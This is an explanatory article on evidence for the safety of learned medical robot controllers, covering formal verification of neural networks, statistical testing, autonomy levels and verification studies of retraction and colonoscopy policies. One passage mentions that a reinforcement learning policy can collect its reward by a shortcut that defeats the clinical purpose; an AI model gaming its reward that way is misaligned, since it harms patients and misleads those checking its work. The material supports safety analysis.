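# Formal Verification and Empirical Testing as Evidence for the Safety of Learned Controllers in Medical Robots

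## What is a safety claim about a learned medical robot controller?

A medical robot is a powered machine that carries out part of a treatment under computer control. Examples include arms that hold surgical instruments, motorised endoscopes (flexible camera tubes that travel through the gut) and pumps that adjust a drug dose based on a sensor reading. The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as equations and rules that a colleague can read and check. Over the past decade, research groups have also built learned controllers, or policies, which are programs, usually neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error.

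A safety claim asserts that a named system satisfies a named property under named conditions, either always or with a stated probability. Nobody can check such a claim by reading a learned controller, because its behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers, none of which amounts to an instruction such as "keep off the bowel". The evidence has to come from formal verification or empirical testing, and both need a precise claim to support. Formal verification proves, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of the system meets a written property for every allowed input. Empirical testing runs the system a finite number of times and uses the outcomes to estimate how often it will fail.

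### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors deliver a reading, the network computes a command from it, motors move the instrument, and the tissue shifts, stretches or bleeds in response. The next reading reflects that response, and the cycle starts again. In the notation of *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026), a policy π with fitted numbers θ maps the current observation o and the robot's own measured state x, at time t, to the next action a:

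a_t = π_θ(o_t, x_t)

The formula describes one pass through the network. It leaves out the patient, whose tissue determines what the next observation will be.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits with two robot arms. Its input is an endoscope image of 320 by 192 pixels and, for each instrument, the shaft's rotation, tilt, and depth through the trocar (the port in the abdominal wall). The network uses the last 0.2 seconds of these readings to compute a sequence of 16 small motions, along with the opening of the instrument's jaws and a request to switch on the electric current that cuts tissue. The software carries out three of the 16 motions, at five per second, and then plans again from new readings. Each arm starts to respond 85 milliseconds after a command and then approaches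 its target gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds.

Errors compound when a controller runs in a loop, because a slightly wrong motion changes what the controller sees, and the next command starts from a scene that may be unlike anything in the training data. This is why open-loop properties, which concern the network's output for a single input, are distinguished from closed-loop properties, which concern how the controller, robot and patient act on one another over time. Yee and colleagues chose among 31 candidate designs by running each in a simulator where its motions affected what happened next, and took the one that performed best. They did not rank the designs by how closely each reproduced a surgeon's recorded motions, an open-loop measure that turned out to be a misleading guide to safety.

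### Learning from demonstrations and learning by reward

Yee and colleagues trained the rabbit policy by learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded sensor reading comes close to the motion an expert made at that moment. They mounted a small sensor unit on a surgeon's hand-held instruments and collected 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, most of them rehearsals of the cut with the electric current off. They then ran the policy on four other live rabbits, and it completed the operation in three. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, used the same method with 160 demonstrations to train an arm in suture following, the assistant's task of grabbing, pulling and releasing the thread at every stitch.

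Reinforcement learning needs no expert motions. The designers write a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and the program tries actions and adjusts the network to raise the total reward. Most early attempts are bad, so training usually happens in a simulator. In one medical example, researchers trained a blood suction policy in a simulator that represents fluid as particles, then moved it to physical set-ups, where it reliably removed clinically meaningful volumes (described in Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*).

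Imitation learning and reinforcement learning fail in different ways. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), a review of 220 studies, describes imitation policies as brittle in situations that the demonstrations did not contain. It also warns that a reinforcement learning policy can collect its reward by a shortcut that defeats the clinical purpose. Training therefore does not show that a controller is safe. A careful surgeon's demonstrations do not show the network how to recover from mistakes the surgeon never made, and a penalty for touching the bowel makes contact rarer without ruling it out.

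### How much autonomy do medical robots have?

The usual scale comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, who proposed six levels by analogy with those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remotely operated arm that scales down the surgeon's hand motion |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot guides or steadies | Software boundaries that keep a tool inside a region |
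| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a task; the robot performs it | Sewing a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
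| 5 | Full autonomy | No human needed | None; science fiction in 2017 |

Most surgical robots cleared in the US have low levels of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

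A robot's autonomy level depends partly on who assigns it. Lee and colleagues used a scale that begins at 1, so the widespread da Vinci system, whose surgeon controls every movement from a console, counts as Level 1. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0, and Pescio and colleagues accordingly describe most commercial systems as Level 0. According to FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, such a device "is not actually a robot". *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, rates robotic bone milling as Level 4 because the machine removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan, whereas Lee and colleagues had put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 replaces the single number with four functions, which are generating an option, selecting it, executing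 it and monitoring it. This description is more useful for a safety claim because it shows which functions a human still performs.

Autonomy is also separate from learning. A bone mill or a laser that reshapes a cornea can work autonomously by executing a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues found only two robots with machine learning on the FDA's own list. Their learned components helped to align the robot with the patient's body, steer the endoscope camera and take measurements, but none cut or sewed anything.

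By late 2026, learned controllers that handle tissue had still not reached routine surgery. Shahid and colleagues found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living person, and most of their evidence came from simulation. Their main search ended in May 2025, but Nordqvist (2026) describes the same situation in a September 2026 survey, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Researchers used simulators to train the tissue-retraction and colonoscopy controllers that have since gone through formal verification. On animal tissue, the imitation-trained robot SRT-H completed a gallbladder procedure on eight specimens outside the body. Tests in live animals include the rabbit appendectomies and, as Yee and colleagues note, earlier simulator-trained policies that retracted tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips. Regulators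 are still gathering views on autonomous machines, and FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for 2 and 3 December.

Explicit safety evidence is scarce in this literature. Shahid and colleagues found safety-constrained training, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulation in fewer than 3% of applied studies.

### The four parts of a safety claim

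A safety claim has four parts: system, property, conditions and strength. If a developer says of a learned suction controller working beside the intestine that "the robot avoids the bowel wall", the statement is vague about the system and property and omits the conditions and strength.

"The robot" in a safety claim might mean the network alone, or the network together with its arm, camera, supervising surgeon and safety filter, a separate component that checks each command and changes it if it would break a stated limit. In the rabbit operations, a request for cutting current had to pass five gates, including two consecutive requests from the network, a closed jaw and an interlock controlled by the operator. Evidence about that system does not carry over to the same network without the gates. A simpler filter was used in an October 2026 experiment in which an AI agent drove an injection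 rig over a mouse's brain. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, a calibration fault produced a target of 34 mm on an axis with a 30 mm range, and the safety checks blocked the move.

The word "avoids" in a safety claim needs a quantity and a threshold. Some robots have to touch the patient to work. Shahid and colleagues cite an ultrasound robot whose designers capped the probe's force at 10 newtons, and note that such limits are specific to the application. For their simulator, Yee and colleagues defined the unacceptable event as the instrument's shaft moving more than 10 mm from the trocar point. A written property like these is a specification, and a proof or a test can check only what the specification states.

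The conditions are the situations the claim covers. For a proof, they are the set of all starting positions, tissue speeds and sensor readings within listed ranges. For a test, they are a population of cases and a method of sampling from it. When the cases met in use differ from those in the test, engineers call the difference distribution shift, and even a different camera can cause it. Yee and colleagues trained a program to recognise the phase of an operation from video, but it failed on images from the endoscope used in the live operations, so the surgeon had to enter the phase by hand.

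Strength, the last part, is either "always" or "with probability at most p, at confidence c". With invented numbers, the developer's sentence becomes this claim for proof:

> In the model, the suction tip moves at no more than 10 mm/s, the bowel wall moves at no more than 5 mm/s, the distance reading is exact, and the arm carries out each command immediately. Under these conditions, network version 3, which issues a command every 0.1 seconds, always keeps the tip at least 2.5 mm from the wall if the tip starts at least 4 mm away.

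Proving this claim would require one fact about the network: for every allowed input with a distance reading below 4 mm, the output moves the tip straight away from the wall at 5 mm/s or more. If the gap is at least 4 mm, it can shrink by at most 15 mm/s × 0.1 s = 1.5 mm before the next command, which leaves at least 2.5 mm. Below 4 mm, the tip retreats at least as fast as the wall can follow, so the gap stops shrinking. A gap of at least 2.5 mm is therefore an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true.

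The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the arm. If this arm lagged like the arms in the rabbit operations, its tip could travel up to another 1.3 mm because of the delay (15 mm/s × 0.085 s) and a further 3.1 mm because of the gradual response (15 mm/s × 0.205 s). Together these exceed the 2.5 mm margin, so the tip could hit the wall even though the network still has the property that the verifier proved.

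The same sentence as a claim for testing reads differently:

> When network version 3 runs on this model of arm under a surgeon's supervision, the probability that the tip touches the bowel wall during a ten-minute suction task is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The tasks are performed on anaesthetised pigs drawn at random from a stated herd. A touch is any contact with the bowel wall that a force sensor at the tip records.

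This claim does not need to mention the arm's lag, smoke, bleeding or sensor drift separately, because the trials include them as often as they occur. However, it allows some contact, and it applies only to pigs from that herd, not to patients.

### Failure probability and confidence

The two percentages in the test claim measure different things. The 5% is the claimed bound on how often the robot's tip touches the wall. The 95% is how often the method would produce a true bound if a developer repeated the whole exercise many times.

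Suppose a robot touches the wall in 5% of tasks, and its developer's rule is to claim a failure probability below 5% after ten runs without contact. The chance that all ten runs avoid contact is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the rule would wrongly clear this robot about six times out of ten. Its confidence level is therefore only about 40%. If the rule required 59 runs without contact, the chance of wrongly clearing the same robot would fall to just under 5%, and the same claim would have 95% confidence.

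Ten runs without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is at most 26%, with 95% confidence, because a robot that fails 26% of the time completes ten runs without a failure about one time in twenty. The same data support a bound of 5%, but with only 40% confidence. A safety claim therefore needs both the bound and the confidence level. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular robot meets the bound. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely good robots were before the test.

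The policy completed three of four rabbit operations, an observed failure rate of 25%. But if the rabbits are treated as random draws from one population, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an incomplete operation is roughly 75%, because a policy that failed on 75% of rabbits would still complete at least three of four operations in about one in twenty such trials.

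## How does a proof about a neural network work?

The proof sketched for the suction robot depends on its network always commanding a fast enough retreat when the tip is too close to the bowel wall. Trial runs of the network cannot establish this. For a network with ten inputs, testing every combination of 100 values per input would take 10^20 runs, and the network could still fail between two neighbouring test points. A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether the retreat is fast enough across the whole range of inputs at once.

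### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs, and a property that the output f(x) must have for every x in X. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output breaks the property. In the suction example, a counterexample would be a set of permitted readings, with the distance below 4 mm, for which the network commands a retreat that is too slow or a movement in the wrong direction. If no counterexample exists, the property holds everywhere in X. Such a property is open-loop, so a claim about how the robot and the patient behave over time needs a further argument.

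The search is hard because every unit of the network applies a non-linear activation function. The unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fitted weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and applies the function to z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active and outputs z when z is positive, and it is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative.

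If the set of active units were fixed, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of a linear formula under linear limits, would then give the worst case exactly. But the pattern of active units changes with the input, and n units allow up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Checking is easy here because one run of the network confirms a proposed counterexample. To show that finding one is hard, they translated a standard hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy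 a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" becomes 1 − c, and a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Adding up n such outputs gives n only when every clause is satisfied. (Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast as well. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and many networks that people actually train are much easier than that.

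### Bounding the output

Most verifiers first try to avoid the patterns by computing a range that is certain to contain the output. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is finished. The simplest way to find such a range is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

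y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It is true, because y is the distance between x1 and x2, which never exceeds 1. In interval arithmetic, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same bounds hold for the second unit, so the upper bound on their sum is 2, which is too high to prove the property.

The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could reach their maxima together. In fact the first outputs 1 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and the second only at the opposite corner. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each half repairs enough of the damage:

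| Region | x1 − x2 | First unit | Second unit | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| x1 from 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| x1 from 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both halves satisfy the property, and together they cover the whole region, so the property is proved.

Proving a tighter bound takes more computation. If the verifier cuts x1 into k equal pieces, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, so proving that y is at most 1.01 takes 100 pieces. Cutting both inputs at 0.5 instead gives a bound of exactly 1 on each of the four boxes. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on where the verifier cuts, and also on the number of inputs, because halving each of 30 inputs just once produces about a billion boxes.

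Linear bound propagation loses less information than interval arithmetic because it keeps a formula in the inputs, whereas interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper limit. Let z = x1 − x2. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. In general, if z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The same rule gives ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2 for the second unit. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1, so the verifier finds the true maximum without splitting the problem into cases.

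The lower bound on ReLU(z) can be any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1. With slopes a and b for the two units, y is at least (a − b)z. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. Verifiers therefore search for good slopes. One of them, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This verifier improves the slopes step by step on a graphics processor, much as training improves a network's weights.

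Straight lines only approximate a unit that can be either active or inactive within the region, called an unstable unit. A stable unit, which stays active or stays inactive throughout the region, is exactly linear there and adds no approximation error. A deep network with a wide input region has many unstable units, and their errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the final bound may be too loose to be useful.

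### Branch and bound, and constraint solving

When a bound is too loose, the verifier divides the problem, as in the table above with x1. Branch and bound does this systematically. The verifier computes a bound on the region and discards the region if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part. Along the way, it tests promising inputs as possible counterexamples.

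A verifier can split a ReLU as well as an input range. One branch assumes that the ReLU's input z is at least 0, the other that z is at most 0, and within each branch the ReLU is linear. In the example, one such split is enough, because y equals z in the first branch and −z in the second, and neither exceeds 1. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to a technique for including these assumptions in the linear bounds. Since a network has finitely many ReLUs, splitting them must eventually produce linear problems, which a computer can solve exactly. In the worst case, a network with n ReLUs produces roughly 2^n of these problems.

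Constraint solving, which comes from a different tradition, uses programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions here are the network's linear equations, one ReLU condition per unit, the limits of the input region, and the negation of the property. Any set of values that meets them all is a counterexample. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases can make the number of combinations grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, delays the splitting. It starts from values that may break some conditions, repairs those conditions one at a time, and splits a ReLU only when it has to. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Marabou, a widely used verifier from 2019, is the successor to Reluplex.

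According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Reluplex is a kind of branch and bound in which each split produces one subproblem for each state of the unit. The two traditions differ in how tight their bounds are and how they choose the next subproblem.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs such as speed and course. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Proof time depended on the size of the region. For one input point on one network, they proved that the network's advice stayed the same throughout five neighbourhoods of increasing size. The proof took 6 seconds for the smallest neighbourhood and about four hours for the largest.

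### What each verdict allows one to say

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the bound of 2 in the example showed. Branch and bound over ReLU units is both sound and complete in theory, but no verifier is complete in practice under a time limit.

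"Proved" means that every input in the region satisfies the property, including inputs that no one has tried. This is much stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, but only within the region and only for the property as written. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, although the robot's computer rounds its numbers. It also assumes that the verifier has no bugs. Some programs print the same verdict without a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples the network's outputs and searches for their extremes, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". A safety claim should therefore state which method produced the verdict.

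A counterexample requires less trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. In the small example, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 disproves the property "y is at most 0.9" because it gives y = 1. A counterexample does not show how common such inputs are, or whether they can occur at all. A box of sensor ranges can contain combinations of readings that no patient would produce.

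When a verifier times out, the result doesn't show whether the safety property holds. If a developer divides the operating range into 100 boxes, and the verifier proves the property for 90 and times out on ten, the developer can claim a proof only for the 90. The timeouts don't make the other ten "probably safe", and a search of them that finds no counterexamples counts as testing. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classifies such a search as falsification, which can expose faults but can't guarantee that none remain.

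### What verifiers could do in 2026

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of what the tools can handle. Its organisers run every entry on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 benchmarks.

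In July 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes. The overall percentage flatters the tools somewhat, because almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, all of which the winner solved. Without them its share is 91%. Individual benchmarks differ much more:

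| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Image classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
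| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | Image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu row shows progress. Some of those instances originally took days and others never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within two minutes per instance. On traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any instance.

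Size alone does not explain these results, since the largest network in the table is fully solved and one of the smallest is not. The VGG-16 properties concern small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, and such a small region of inputs leaves few units unstable. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

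Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent robot policies, are also difficult to verify because they contain non-linear operations that are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU. To make verification feasible, the ViT benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and one standard component replaced. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Although the properties allow each colour value to change by just one brightness level out of 255, the winner settled only 62% of the instances. The benchmark, like the CIFAR-100 one, had already excluded instances that a basic method could prove, so the remaining ones were harder.

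Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. In another benchmark, the same type of classifier was right on 84% of test images when trained and checked for changes of 2 brightness levels. When trained and checked for changes of 8 levels, it was right on 57%, and the verifier could certify only 35% of images as both correct and stable.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. They counted one result that was wrong or lacked a counterexample against alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner, and 94 against NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. The winner's error came in a benchmark that tests soundness by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches tend to miss them. Vibecheck, which Stony Brook University researchers built in two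 months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 instances solved and no such errors.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark, 77 more than the winner, but this result calls for particular caution. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also returned ten wrong or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition. Its 200 proofs may be genuine, but nothing in the competition confirms them. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal that every "proved" result should come with a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer of a medical robot would do well to run two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

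### The gap to current robot policies

Policies that control a robot from camera images are now far larger than any network in the competition. OpenVLA, a general-purpose policy that takes images and a written instruction, has 7 billion parameters (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Open-H-Embodiment*). The same paper introduces GR00T-H, which it presents as the first open model of this type for medical robotics. A more recent model in the same family, GR00T-N1.7-3B, has 3 billion parameters, according to its name. *ScaleVLA* (2026) extends the approach to 552 billion. VGG-16 is 20 to 50 times smaller than the 3-billion and 7-billion models and 4,000 times smaller than the 552-billion one. The vision transformers in the competition, which are closer in architecture to these policies, are about 40,000 times smaller than the 3-billion model. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based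 Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks with billions of parameters put formal verification out of reach for most realistic vision systems, and Manganaris and colleagues also regard large policies as a bottleneck.

Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem. A proof also needs a written definition of its input region, and nobody can write one for "all endoscope images in which the bowel wall is closer than 4 mm". The suction example avoided this difficulty by assuming a distance reading, a single number with a clear meaning. Competition benchmarks start from one recorded image and allow small changes to its pixels. The rabbit policy's colour endoscope image contains 184,320 numbers, slightly more than the 150,528 that VGG-16 takes. Even if the policy's network were as easy to verify as VGG-16, a proof of this kind would show only that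 its command hardly changes when one particular image changes slightly. The next patient's images would almost certainly fall outside the region covered, even if the proof were repeated for a million other recorded images.

For now, this rules out any claim that an image-based surgical policy is proved safe from camera to command. Searching such a policy for counterexamples is still possible, since that only requires running the network. Proofs also remain feasible for small networks that act on a few measured quantities. One competition benchmark uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the input region is the entire range of states under consideration. The winner settled all 12 instances, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

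Dividing a vision-based system into parts can sometimes make a proof possible. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that replace the vision network with an assumption about its error, for example that its estimate of a distance is never off by more than a stated amount, and then prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the assumption holds. Verifiers cannot prove the assumption itself, because it compares the network's estimate with the true state of the world, which is not in the network's input. The evidence for it has to come from measurements.

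## What did formal verification find in surgical controllers?

Verifiers can handle small networks that act on a few measured quantities, including two surgical controllers from simulation studies. One lifts fat away from a kidney, and the other steers an endoscope through the colon. Overlapping teams at the University of Verona and the Technical University of Catalonia trained networks for both tasks by reinforcement learning, then checked whether the networks' commands satisfied written properties. The networks performed their tasks well, but nearly all of them violated at least one property.

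### Lifting fat off a kidney

Before surgeons can remove a kidney tumour, they have to pull back the fat that covers it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to do this with one arm of a simulated da Vinci robot. The network receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, three coordinates for the instrument's tip, three for its current target, and the distance between the two. The target is the tumour until the gripper closes on the fat, and then the place where the fat should be lifted. Along each of the three spatial axes, the network can move the tip 0.5 mm in either direction or keep it still. It receives no images because the simulation supplies the positions of the organs and the tumour, as if from scans made before the operation.

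The reward rises as the tip approaches its target. Pore and colleagues trained one network on this reward with a penalty of 1 for every step in which the tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. The penalty is severe because the rest of the reward lies between −1 and 0. They trained a second network without the penalty. Both learned the whole task in about 1.6 million steps and exposed the tumour about equally well, scoring an average of 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it.

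The specification has 11 limits on the workspace. Five apply while the tip approaches the tumour with nothing above it in the way, and six apply while it lifts the fat. The property for each limit requires that, for every input in a given range, the move that would cross the limit scores lower than an alternative. The verifier computed bounds by interval arithmetic and kept halving the input region until it could decide whether the property held on each piece. It then calculated the violation rate, which is the share of the region's volume where the network breaks the property.

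| Phase | Workspace limit | Violation rate, trained with penalties | Violation rate, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | x, lower (spinal column side) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach | x, upper | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Approach | y, lower | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Approach | z, lower | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach | z, upper | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Lift | x, lower | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Lift | x, upper | 0.0% | 20.7% |
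| Lift | y, lower | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Lift | y, upper | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lift | z, lower | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lift | z, upper | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalties clearly helped, but the most worrying result was far worse than the 3.07% average. On the side of the spinal column, where a collision could do serious harm, the penalised network preferred the forbidden move on almost a quarter of the region. The average also depends on which properties the designers chose to list. Every network in the study satisfied two of the 11 properties, and without those two the penalised network's average would be 3.76%. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some properties matter more than others and suggest giving the more important ones more weight.

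Pore and colleagues state in their abstract that the analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence", but the verifier disproved two of the 11 properties for the penalised network. The other nine are proved only if their violation rates are exactly zero, and the published rates are rounded to one decimal place. The properties also compare scores, so they constrain the robot only if it always carries out the highest-scoring move. The researchers mention that their agent selects moves "with some stochasticity", so it could occasionally carry out a lower-scoring one.

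Penalties worked unevenly in other networks in the study. Halfway through training, the penalised network had an average violation rate of 39.31%, worse than the network that never received penalties. Another network, penalised for breaking only three of the approach limits, had a violation rate of zero on all three, including the one beside the spinal column, but it broke the upper z limit on 100% of the region. Pore and colleagues suspect that a network may compensate for one restriction by moving more freely elsewhere. A developer who verified only the three penalised limits would have missed the upper z violations.

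### Why the violation rate is not a failure probability

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which gives an algorithm for computing the rate exactly, also allows it to be read as a probability, but this is correct only if every input in the region is equally likely. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), which introduced the measure, explicitly warns against reading it as a probability. According to that paper, the rate ignores how often each state occurs in use, so it may be higher or lower than the true probability.

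The retraction study supports this warning. Pore and colleagues ran the penalised network for 1,000 simulated episodes and plotted two of its inputs, the tip's height and its distance from the target. The states the robot visited lay close to a straight line. Most of the violating inputs lay elsewhere, at heights between 0 and 0.2 and distances between 0.5 and 0.8 on the normalised scales.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and every input in that patch breaks the property. The violation rate on this two-dimensional slice would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. With that same rate, a robot whose path never enters the patch would break the property in none of its operations, while a robot that starts every operation inside the patch would break it in all of them. A different starting position or patient anatomy could move a robot from one case towards the other without any change to the network.

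The rate also depends on the size of the region. Doubling a region by adding only inputs on which the network behaves correctly would cut a rate of 24.4% to 12.2% without making the robot safer. Pore and colleagues label each limit by direction and phase but do not give the input ranges, so readers cannot tell how large the regions were.

The rate also applies to a single decision, and an operation involves many. Moving the tip 50 mm in one direction takes 100 steps of 0.5 mm. If each step had an independent 3.07% chance of a violation, only about 4% of such movements (0.9693^100) would be free of violations. The penalised network almost certainly did much better in simulation, because it rarely reached the violating states.

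Estimating how often violations occur requires counting them in runs. If Pore and colleagues had counted no violations in their 1,000 episodes, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation was at most 0.3% per simulated episode. They reported only that the network "rarely" met such states, which does not support a numerical bound.

The violation rate is still useful for other purposes. A verdict of "violated" does not distinguish a network that fails on one input in a billion from one that fails everywhere, and *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for measuring the size of the unsafe region. Engineers can use the rate to rank networks on a fixed region, and the list of violating pieces of that region shows them which situations to test, or to block while the robot is running. Pore and colleagues planned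 to use their verifier during operation to block such situations.

### Steering an endoscope through the colon

Two years later, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used verification to choose between networks. The simulated endoscope tip is a capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide with a camera at the front. It travels through four deformable colon models that the researchers built from CT scans. Earlier systems steered towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. On a sharp bend, that rule drives the tip towards the inner wall.

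The network receives the camera image as a four-by-four grid of average brightness values between 0 and 1. Corsi and colleagues chose this coarse input partly to make verification easier. The network has five commands: up, down, left, right and "center", which stops the tip from turning. The tip advances at 3 mm/s under every command, and the four turning commands rotate it at 0.017 radians (about one degree) per second.

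A wall close to the camera reflects a lot of light, so the researchers used brightness as a sign of closeness. They wrote four properties, one for each side of the image. The property for the upper wall is:

> If all four squares in the top row have a brightness between 0.8 and 1, and the other twelve have a brightness between 0 and 0.6, the network does not command "up".

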